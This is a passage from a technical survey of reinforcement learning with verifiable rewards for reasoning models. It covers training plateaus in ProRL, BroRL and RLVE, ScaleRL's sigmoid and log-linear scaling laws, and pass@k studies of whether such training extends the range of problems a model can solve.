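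The theorem covers only one update and one-token answers. Real solutions are thousands of tokens long, and 512 rollouts are a tiny fraction of the possible solutions. The theorem gives a reason why small groups of rollouts might waste or undo progress, but it doesn't establish that this is why the ProRL model stopped improving.

Larger groups also don't produce more correct answers for the same number of rollouts. On problems with a 1% success rate, 512 rollouts yield about five correct answers on average, whether they are all spent on one problem or split evenly across 32. The benefit must come from steadier updates on each problem and from less waste. Liu and colleagues measured less waste, since dynamic sampling kept 62% of the rollouts instead of 41%. Their GPUs also generated rollouts about twice as fast, because producing many answers to one prompt uses the hardware more efficiently.

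After 191 steps, BroRL had gained 1.34 points in mathematics, 2.20 in code and 1.80 on Reasoning Gym. But it had used more computing time than the continued ProRL run, so the 134-step row is a fairer comparison. At 134 steps, BroRL had used slightly less computing time than the 535-step ProRL model and led it by 0.83, 0.74 and 1.37 points respectively.

The gain in code is the most convincing, because scores rose on all four code benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Nearly all the gain in mathematics comes from AIME 2024, which rose by 7.9 points, or about 2.4 of the 30 problems. The average of the other five mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.03 points. On this evidence, BroRL hardly raised performance in mathematics above the plateau.

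Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal computing time on more than 10,000 test problems. BroRL scored 0.33 percentage points higher, and the difference was highly significant in a paired test (t = 4.84). That test accounts for random variation in the choice of problems but not in training, and each method was trained only once. Neither method improved consistently on a few benchmarks, and the team suspected that 512 rollouts were still too few for the hardest problems.

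It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the number of rollouts per problem. BroRL raised that number from 16 to 512 and cut the problems per step from 512 to 128, so each step had eight times as many rollouts in total. It also raised the learning rate to match. A run with 16 rollouts per problem and an equally large batch would have separated the effect of rollouts per problem from the effects of the other changes. Liu and colleagues tried no values between 16 and 512 rollouts per problem.

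In Nvidia's longer run, 419 steps of training took about 25,200 H100 hours, probably more than all the model's earlier reinforcement learning. They raised scores over the saturated checkpoint by 1.97 points in mathematics, 4.64 in code and 2.11 on Reasoning Gym. More than half of the H100 hours went on the steps after step 191, which added 2.4 points in code but only 0.6 in mathematics and 0.3 on Reasoning Gym.

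### RLVE: problems that become harder as the model improves

Zeng and colleagues changed the problems instead. They wrote 400 environments, each a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind and checks the answers. The tasks include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles, finding integrals and finding a path that visits every point of a network once. The model has to work through them in text, without running code.

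The checking program's task is often much easier than the model's. To set an integration problem, for instance, the program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. It can check the model's answer by differentiating it, so it never has to integrate.

Every environment has a difficulty level that starts at zero and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, each level makes the list about 10% longer. The method, reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments (RLVE), sets the level separately for each environment:

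1. Each new problem gets a level drawn at random from the environment's current range, which at first contains only level 0.
2. The trainer tracks accuracy at the highest level in the range.
3. After at least eight problems' worth of rollouts at that level, it checks whether accuracy has reached 90%.
4. If so, it adds the next level. Once the range exceeds four levels, it drops the lowest.
5. The count starts again, whether or not the level has changed.

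The aim is to keep the effective prompt ratio high. Zeng and colleagues use this term for the share of problems whose rollouts do not all receive the same reward. Dynamic sampling discards the other problems, so at a ratio of 25%, the model has to attempt four problems for every one it learns from.

They tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning, using sorting and multiplication. When they fixed the difficulty at levels 0 and 1, the model mastered the problems, the ratio fell to zero and learning stopped. When they spread the difficulty evenly over levels 0 to 100, the ratio stayed above zero, but most problems were unsuitable and the model learned slowly. Adaptive difficulty kept the ratio highest, and on the training task it matched or beat a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though the test problems came from that range.

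A single fixed range is harder to choose for many tasks at once. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the top level varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but still did worse.

#### The number of environments

Zeng and colleagues tested whether variety matters as well as difficulty by training on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and evaluating on 2,500 problems from 50 others. They used four starting models: the Qwen base model, the distilled model that ProRL started from, and two models already trained with RLVR, DeepScaleR-1.5B and the saturated ProRL-1.5B-v2. Training on more environments improved all four models' accuracy on the unseen ones.

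Even one environment can generate endless problems, so the amount of data can't explain this result. The model needs different kinds of problems rather than more of one kind. But the 50 test environments come from the same collection as the training ones, so the experiment measures transfer between related puzzles. Each smaller set was also part of the larger ones, and a different first environment might have given a different curve.

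#### Results from the saturated checkpoint

Zeng and colleagues further trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 environments for about 1,100 H100 hours. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points, while the original recipe had gained 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. The new training therefore gained more than 20 times as much per hour of computing. Much of the improvement is transfer, because the environments were not designed to imitate the benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and logical reasoning.

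Two of the six benchmarks are AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so a chance swing of three points on both would move the average by one point. That could explain the 0.49 but not the 3.37.

The new data may not account for all of the improvement. Zeng and colleagues trained with DAPO, while ProRL v2 used a different way of scaling the advantages and a length penalty. Running DAPO on the original ProRL problems would have shown how much the algorithm contributed. They did run a controlled comparison of training data on another model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had been through SFT but no reinforcement learning for reasoning. With the same training setup, training on RLVE scored about two points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of hard mathematics problems. This is evidence that the new data helped, although that model was not saturated.

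ProRL's own data already included 37,000 generated puzzles of 96 kinds, so generated puzzles alone can't explain RLVE's advantage. The likelier reasons are the adaptive difficulty and the greater number of tasks. Building a broad set of environments takes a lot of work. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 by hand after finding that leading language models were poor at producing reliable ones.

### What had saturated

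BroRL improved the model with the same problems, and RLVE improved it faster with different ones. Neither should have helped if the weights had reached the limit of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model can learn, so the plateau was due at least partly to the combination of data and recipe. BroRL's gain also means that the old problems were exhausted only for training with 16 rollouts.

Some plateaus have a simpler cause, such as the learning-rate schedule. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a run that had apparently levelled off at 30.0% accuracy reached 40.8% after 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. The original ProRL recipe already used a constant rate, so the schedule is a less likely explanation for the plateau in Nvidia's model.

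The result doesn't rule out a limit set by the model's size or pretraining. The gains were modest, and BroRL's progress in mathematics and puzzles was slowing again by the end. Developers can also find plenty of medium-difficulty problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas a much stronger model solves most of what is available. INTELLECT-2 gained little even though its problems were largely new to the run. RLVE suggests that more varied and better-matched problems might have helped, but nobody has tried its 400 environments on QwQ-32B.

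### Learning from problems the model already solves

New environments take work to build, so several teams in 2026 looked for ways to reuse problems that a model already solves. Kim and colleagues did this with the distilled model that ProRL started from, using the 2,147 MATH problems that the model had failed only occasionally. Ordinary RLVR on these problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%.

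Their alternative, failure-prefix conditioning, starts the model partway through one of its own mistakes. For each problem, they took a wrong answer, cut it off at nine different points and measured how often the model recovered from each. They kept the opening from which the model succeeded closest to half the time, where the training signal is strongest, and trained it to continue from there. Average accuracy rose to 44.5%. Training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems gave 44.0%, so with this method the solved problems were about as useful as new ones.

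Training for longer on the same openings did not improve accuracy further. When Kim and colleagues collected new mistakes from the improved model and repeated the process, accuracy rose another half point to 45.0%. The gain is small, but it is consistent with a data set that stops helping one version of the model and can be refreshed for the next.

The method also made the model somewhat worse at building on a good start to a solution, though better at abandoning a bad one. On a set of MATH problems, giving the trained model the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original model. Giving it the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original.

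In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which had already been through post-training, with their long reasoning mode switched off. They used only MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. In each group of eight rollouts, they included two that the model had written after being told to produce a wrong solution.

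| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two deliberately wrong rollouts | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Correct rollouts with the final answer replaced | 27.70 | 33.38 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. Ordinary GRPO still raised the 4B model's score by three points, probably because a model can answer a problem correctly eight times in a row and still sometimes fail it. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time passes that filter 43% of the time.

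The last row matters most for understanding saturation. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution also creates a difference in reward within the group, but it made both models worse than no training. The update then penalises sound reasoning for a wrong answer that doesn't follow from it. Adding imaginary rollouts with zero reward, so that every correct answer counted as better than average, also made the 4B model perform worse than ordinary GRPO did. Restoring a nonzero advantage is therefore not enough, because the wrong rollouts also have to contain mistakes that the model should learn to avoid.

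A third method has produced conflicting results. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group by choosing evenly among the most likely next tokens, so that less favoured lines of reasoning appeared more often. Qwen3-4B trained this way on MATH scored 41.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.6% for ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their fully solved problems and got 10.7% on the same test, far below the 27.4% from their own GRPO run, although the method did help their 1.7B model. The two GRPO baselines are close, so the disagreement probably comes from the training problems or from how each team applied the method.

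### Plateaus in 4B and 8B models

Two other studies resumed training somewhat larger models after a plateau, although their runs were far shorter than Nvidia's. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR for 100 steps and chose a checkpoint at which neither reward nor test scores had improved for 30 steps. They then turned to 197 problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts.

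For each problem, the model compared a failed attempt with a reference solution and wrote itself a hint that left out the answer. It then rewrote the attempt from a point where the hint made a large difference, using only tokens it would have given a probability above 2% without the hint. Up to four rounds of this produced correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems. The team fine-tuned the model on these solutions and resumed the original reinforcement learning.

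The average score on three mathematics contests reached 66.8%, compared with 61.9% when the same reinforcement learning continued. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 57.4% and 52.2%. The team reported the checkpoint from each method that scored best on the test problems, so these scores are all somewhat optimistic. The method also uses full reference solutions, while ordinary RLVR uses only the final answers.

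Correct solutions alone did not produce this gain. When the 8B model could see the reference while writing its solutions, it covered all 197 problems, but training on those solutions led to a score of only 62.0%. They tended to rely on information the model would not have in a test. As with the deliberately wrong rollouts, the examples helped only when they resembled reasoning the model could have produced on its own.

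In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026), a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B levelled off after 200 steps, with an average of 57.4% on five benchmarks. The researchers resumed it on the same data, changing only how they calculated the advantages, and the average reached 65.0% within 30 steps. A run that used the new method from the beginning peaked at 65.7%. In this case, levelling off with one method barely reduced what the model could reach with a better one, but 200 steps are a small fraction of the training Nvidia's model had received.

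## ScaleRL: curves that predict where gains level off

Nvidia's researchers found the ProRL plateau by training until the scores almost stopped rising. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such plateaus from the early part of a run. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and led to a training recipe they called ScaleRL.

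Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems. The model had already been through SFT on written reasoning, and the paper describes no earlier reinforcement learning. The team kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of those problems and recorded the pass rate, which is the average share of correct answers.

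### The sigmoid curve

They fitted the pass rate with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate before that training begins. The other three values come from the fit.

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
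- B sets the steepness. With a larger B, the model makes most of its gain within a narrower range of compute.

In an example with invented numbers, R₀ = 0.40, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute from 2,000 to 4,000 hours raises the pass rate 3.3 points, from 50.0% to 53.3%. Doubling it from 8,000 to 16,000 hours takes four times as many extra hours but raises the pass rate only 1.8 points, from 56.0% to 57.8%.

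Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early progress was fast and often irregular. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treated differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

The largest ScaleRL test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling on the score of 0.645, and the scores in the second half followed the curve closely. A power law, R = A − D/C^B, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data. Excluding the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's at 0.645.

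### Choices that raised the ceiling

The team first changed one setting at a time in a recipe close to GRPO. The clearest gain came from calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Higher precision helps because one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO's updates depend on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors matter.

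Replacing DAPO's update rule with either CISPO or GSPO, two newer rules, also raised the ceiling considerably. CISPO limits the weight of a token's update, whereas ordinary clipping can remove the token from the update altogether. It also helped to leave out groups whose rollouts all got the same reward, and to permanently drop any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Sending new weights to machines while they were still generating answers made the approach much faster but left the ceiling about the same. Different ways of scaling the advantages gave similar results.

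Khatri and colleagues then combined the best settings into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time all the ceilings were within the margin of error. Going back to DAPO's update rule lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so the model progressed more slowly towards about the same ceiling. Lower precision also made little difference to the 8B model, although it still hurt a larger one. A setting that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore add nothing to the ceiling of a strong one, probably because several of the settings correct the same instabilities.

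The larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (17 billion in Scout's case). The table compares it with variations on the 8B run. The standard run used 768 rollouts per step (16 for each of 48 problems) and limited each answer to about 14,000 tokens.

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B run | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
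| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8 rollouts per problem | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Mathematics and code, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

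Larger batches and longer answers both raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model then needed about four times as much compute to get halfway to it. The settings with the lower ceiling would have looked better in a short trial.

Scout had by far the highest ceiling, and it passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the INTELLECT-2 team's view that a better starting model would bring larger gains. But the comparison leaves out pretraining compute, and Scout differs from the 8B model in design as well as size.

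Part of BroRL's gain may have come from its larger batches, since it increased both the batch size and the rollouts per problem. In ScaleRL, a larger batch raised the performance ceiling, while changing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 within a fixed batch made little difference.

But 32 rollouts per problem is far below BroRL's 512. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 2,048, starting from instruction-tuned models. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and levelled off early. With enough compute, using more rollouts per problem worked better, even when the total batch was held fixed. The benefit ended at about 512, and the team argued that a limit of this kind is to be expected when the model and the problem set stay the same.

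### The log-linear law

Several papers from 2026 use a simpler formula, a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R_ref + s × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at some reference amount of compute, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, s, to the pass rate. The line has no ceiling, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually fail.

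In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a straight line as an approximation to the middle of the sigmoid. They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then used GRPO on chess puzzles. Most of their 36 runs ended before the scores levelled off. In such runs, very different ceilings fit the data about equally well, and fitting a straight line doesn't require choosing one.

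Only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, trained long enough to show a ceiling. The ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 across ten runs and was higher for models that had learned more in pretraining. In the larger set of runs, s also rose with the amount of pretraining data. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described a similar trend in a much larger model. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Accuracy on a held-out set also rose smoothly, but Meta published no fitted values.

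Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different law that sometimes goes by the same name. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the logarithm of the error rate, 1 − R, fell linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected, with the ceiling fixed at 100%, and it fitted extremely well over the range tested. The sigmoid, the straight line and the power law therefore all describe existing runs well but predict very different results from unlimited training.

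### A test of both laws

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid and log-linear laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning, in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other with 5,000 programming problems added. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

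Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well, accounting for between 84% and 99% of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and the team could not have determined from these early fits which law would better predict each run's later scores. In the later steps, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added code began to level off, so the sigmoid was more accurate and the straight line increasingly overestimated the scores.

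Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute. They were less reliable for code and for ACPBench, a planning test. For code, noise is probably part of the reason, because LiveCodeBench scores had risen by only six to seven points by step 200, which makes the trend harder to see.

The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-range predictions. For the run with added code, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, was 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against reading these values as long-run limits.

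They also derived both laws from a simplified model in which training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work. In that model, each law is accurate only over a limited range of compute, which is consistent with what they observed. Khatri and colleagues had a stronger basis for their ceiling of 0.645, because they fitted their curve to 50,000 GPU-hours of a stable run and then checked it against the next 50,000.

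### Scores outside the training distribution

The ScaleRL curves predict validation scores, which are measured on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. They don't predict whether gains will transfer to other benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 tended to rise along with validation scores, but in runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising. Larger batches, longer answers and larger models seemed to help with transfer, though the team left a full study of it to others.

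Tan and colleagues found a wider gap between mathematics and other domains. As the error rate on held-out mathematics problems fell along their predicted line, scores in code and science barely improved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The Qwen3-14B runs also got worse at some tasks outside mathematics.

### Further training near the ceiling

These fits all started from base models, models fresh from SFT or general instruction-tuned models, none of which had been heavily trained with RL. However, the second half of the 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run comes close to testing a heavily trained model, since the model had had 50,000 GPU-hours of RLVR by then. According to the fitted values, it had made 93% of its total possible gain by that point and 98% by the end. The second 50,000 hours therefore added about 5% of the total possible gain, which is at most three percentage points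 whatever the initial pass rate was.

Shen and colleagues give a formula for the slope at any point on the sigmoid:

s ≈ B × ln(10) × (R − R₀) / (A − R₀) × (A − R)

The last factor is the distance left to the ceiling, so the slope shrinks towards zero as the model approaches the ceiling. In the illustrative example, the slope is about 11.5 points per tenfold increase in compute when the pass rate is 50%, but only 2.2 points when it is 59%. The model reaches 59% after 38,000 hours, and another 38,000 would add half a point. The chess experiments showed the same effect on the easiest puzzles, where the larger models quickly approached their ceiling and had low slopes.

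These calculations apply only if the data and the recipe stay the same. New problems or a different algorithm produce a new curve, which may level off at a higher point, as RLVE's gains on the ProRL model suggest.

A low ceiling also does not fully explain INTELLECT-2's results. If QwQ-32B had started near its ceiling on the new training problems, the training reward should have stayed nearly flat too, but it rose clearly. Unless the whole rise came from adapting to the length instructions, part of the problem was that gains on the training problems did not transfer to other problems, and these curves do not measure transfer.

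Gains can also be small without any ceiling, because the extra training is short compared with what came before. By Zeng and colleagues' figures, the continued ProRL run that gained 0.49 points added at most 18% to the model's earlier compute. Under the log-linear law, 18% more compute brings about 7% of the gain from a tenfold increase. A continuation that short can't show whether the model has reached its ceiling or is still improving at a steady logarithmic rate.

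## Repeated-sampling tests of whether new problems become solvable

The ScaleRL curves describe accuracy, which can rise because a model learns to solve problems that were out of its reach or because it becomes more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how much of RLVR's benefit comes from each. This matters for further training because once a model almost always solves the problems within its reach, its score can rise further only if it learns to solve new ones.

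To distinguish new abilities from greater reliability, the studies in this dispute sample hundreds or thousands of answers to each problem and compare pass@k before and after training.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a benchmark has only two problems, A and B, and RLVR changes a model's chance of solving them as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@1024 |
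|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.155 | about 1.0 |
| After RLVR | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Before training, the chance that all 1,024 attempts at B fail is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, which is close to zero. After training, it is 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 0.36, so pass@1024 on B falls to 0.64 and the mean pass@1024 falls to 0.82. The trained model has the higher mean pass@k only up to seven attempts.

The trained model can still solve B, and almost certainly would if given 10,000 attempts. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so "unsolvable" in these studies means unsolved within a stated number of attempts.

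GRPO tends to favour problems like A. A group of 16 rollouts almost always contains both right and wrong answers for A, but contains a correct answer for B only 15% of the time. Most updates therefore come from A, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, those updates can make the approach that B needs less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that coverage losses fall mainly on problems like B, because training can commit the model to another approach before it has sampled a rare correct one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses the trade-off mathematically and derives a limit on how often the two models' pass@k curves can cross.

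### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics comparisons used Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. None of these models had undergone reinforcement learning before other teams trained them with RLVR, mostly on GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks.

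The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two trained models, one of them the DAPO model, led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew. Results were similar on the programming tests, where training started from an instruction-tuned model in one case and a distilled model in the other.

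The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting coding model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not.

To test whether the trained model's reasoning was also familiar to the base model, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity:

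PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of an answer, and P is the probability the model gives each token. A low perplexity means the model is likely to write that answer. The comparison used 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of its range for its own answers, so the trained model was writing the kind of solution the base model was already likely to write.

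The overlap in solved problems is stronger evidence than the perplexity result, which covers only two problems. Perplexity is also an average, so a rare but decisive step can barely affect it. If the base model would choose one crucial token only once in a thousand tries, that token raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 0.7%.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR, can give a model ways of reasoning that its base model lacks.

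### Coverage during a longer run

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested three checkpoints on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. With 128 problems per step, the full run went through the training set about 29 times, so it shows the effect of continued training on a small, familiar set. Five other algorithms gave similar coverage after a comparable amount of training.

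Falling entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more frequent, until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty during training left accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly.

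### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model that varies its answers widely might therefore seem to have broader ability than a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On harder AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to account for most of the base models' lead, although the AIME sample is very small.

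Judging whether the reasoning is valid is also difficult. The paper prints as correct one base-model answer that adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The curves also crossed in programming, which mostly avoids this problem because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

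### ProRL and the "invisible leash"

Nvidia's ProRL team answered that most RLVR runs were too short and stayed in subjects the starting models already knew well. They argued that prolonged training could extend the range of problems a model can solve, especially on tasks where it had been weak. They started from a distilled model that had no earlier RLVR.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on Nvidia's own models in *The Invisible Leash*. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The team sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 to most other problems, then compared the trained and starting models question by question.

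| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after RLVR | Only before RLVR | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, the checkpoint that later proved saturated, lost 175 and gained 48. On AIME 2024, its predecessor solved 25 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while the distilled model solved 28. The paper calls this tendency to stay near the starting model's solutions the "leash".

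However, the results on individual puzzles partly support Nvidia. On three puzzle types, including a harder form of graph colouring and BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, ProRL still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On the easier form of graph colouring, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had mainly made the model more reliable. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%.

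Longer training had little effect on total coverage. ProRL v2 had about 1,000 more training steps than v1, but both solved 2,436 questions. Relative to the distilled model, v2 gained 12 more questions than v1 did and lost 12 more. This gives little support to the idea that longer training alone extends coverage, but it shows that coverage does not have to keep falling in a long run with varied data and measures to preserve entropy.

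High token entropy does not guarantee varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models were less certain about the next token on average than their starting models, but gave less varied final answers. Such a model may phrase its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same answer. Preventing entropy collapse may therefore help training without preserving the rare solutions that matter for coverage.

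They also compared SFT with DAPO by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same mathematics problems. SFT maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). This agrees with the distillation result of Yue and colleagues.

### Overtraining on solved problems

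A model's coverage can fall even if it has learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes these losses to continued training on problems the model could already solve.

A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is about 198 at p = 0.001 and 20 at p = 0.01, but almost zero at p = 0.125. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, further training on that problem probably can't raise its pass@256 much. Ordinary RLVR still trains on such problems, and each update favours the correct approaches that the model already samples most often.

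Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on MATH for 20 passes through the data. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Over the last three quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% as the model's answers became less varied.

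They then updated the model only on problems with no success among eight rollouts. GRPO produces no update from such groups, so they gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, much as Nie and colleagues had done. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two hard benchmarks they tested. Training only on groups with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

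This is good evidence that RLVR does not have to reduce coverage. It is weaker evidence about new abilities, because these updates only made common mistakes less likely and never reinforced a correct solution.

Chen and colleagues developed a practical method that weights each problem by how much it can still add to pass@k. With eight rollouts per problem and the default settings, about two thirds of the total weight goes to problems with no successes, and problems with four or more successes get none. It also gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones.

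| Benchmark | Base model pass@256 | Plain policy gradient | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the method preserved coverage but did not extend it. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. The method also lost some single-attempt accuracy, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

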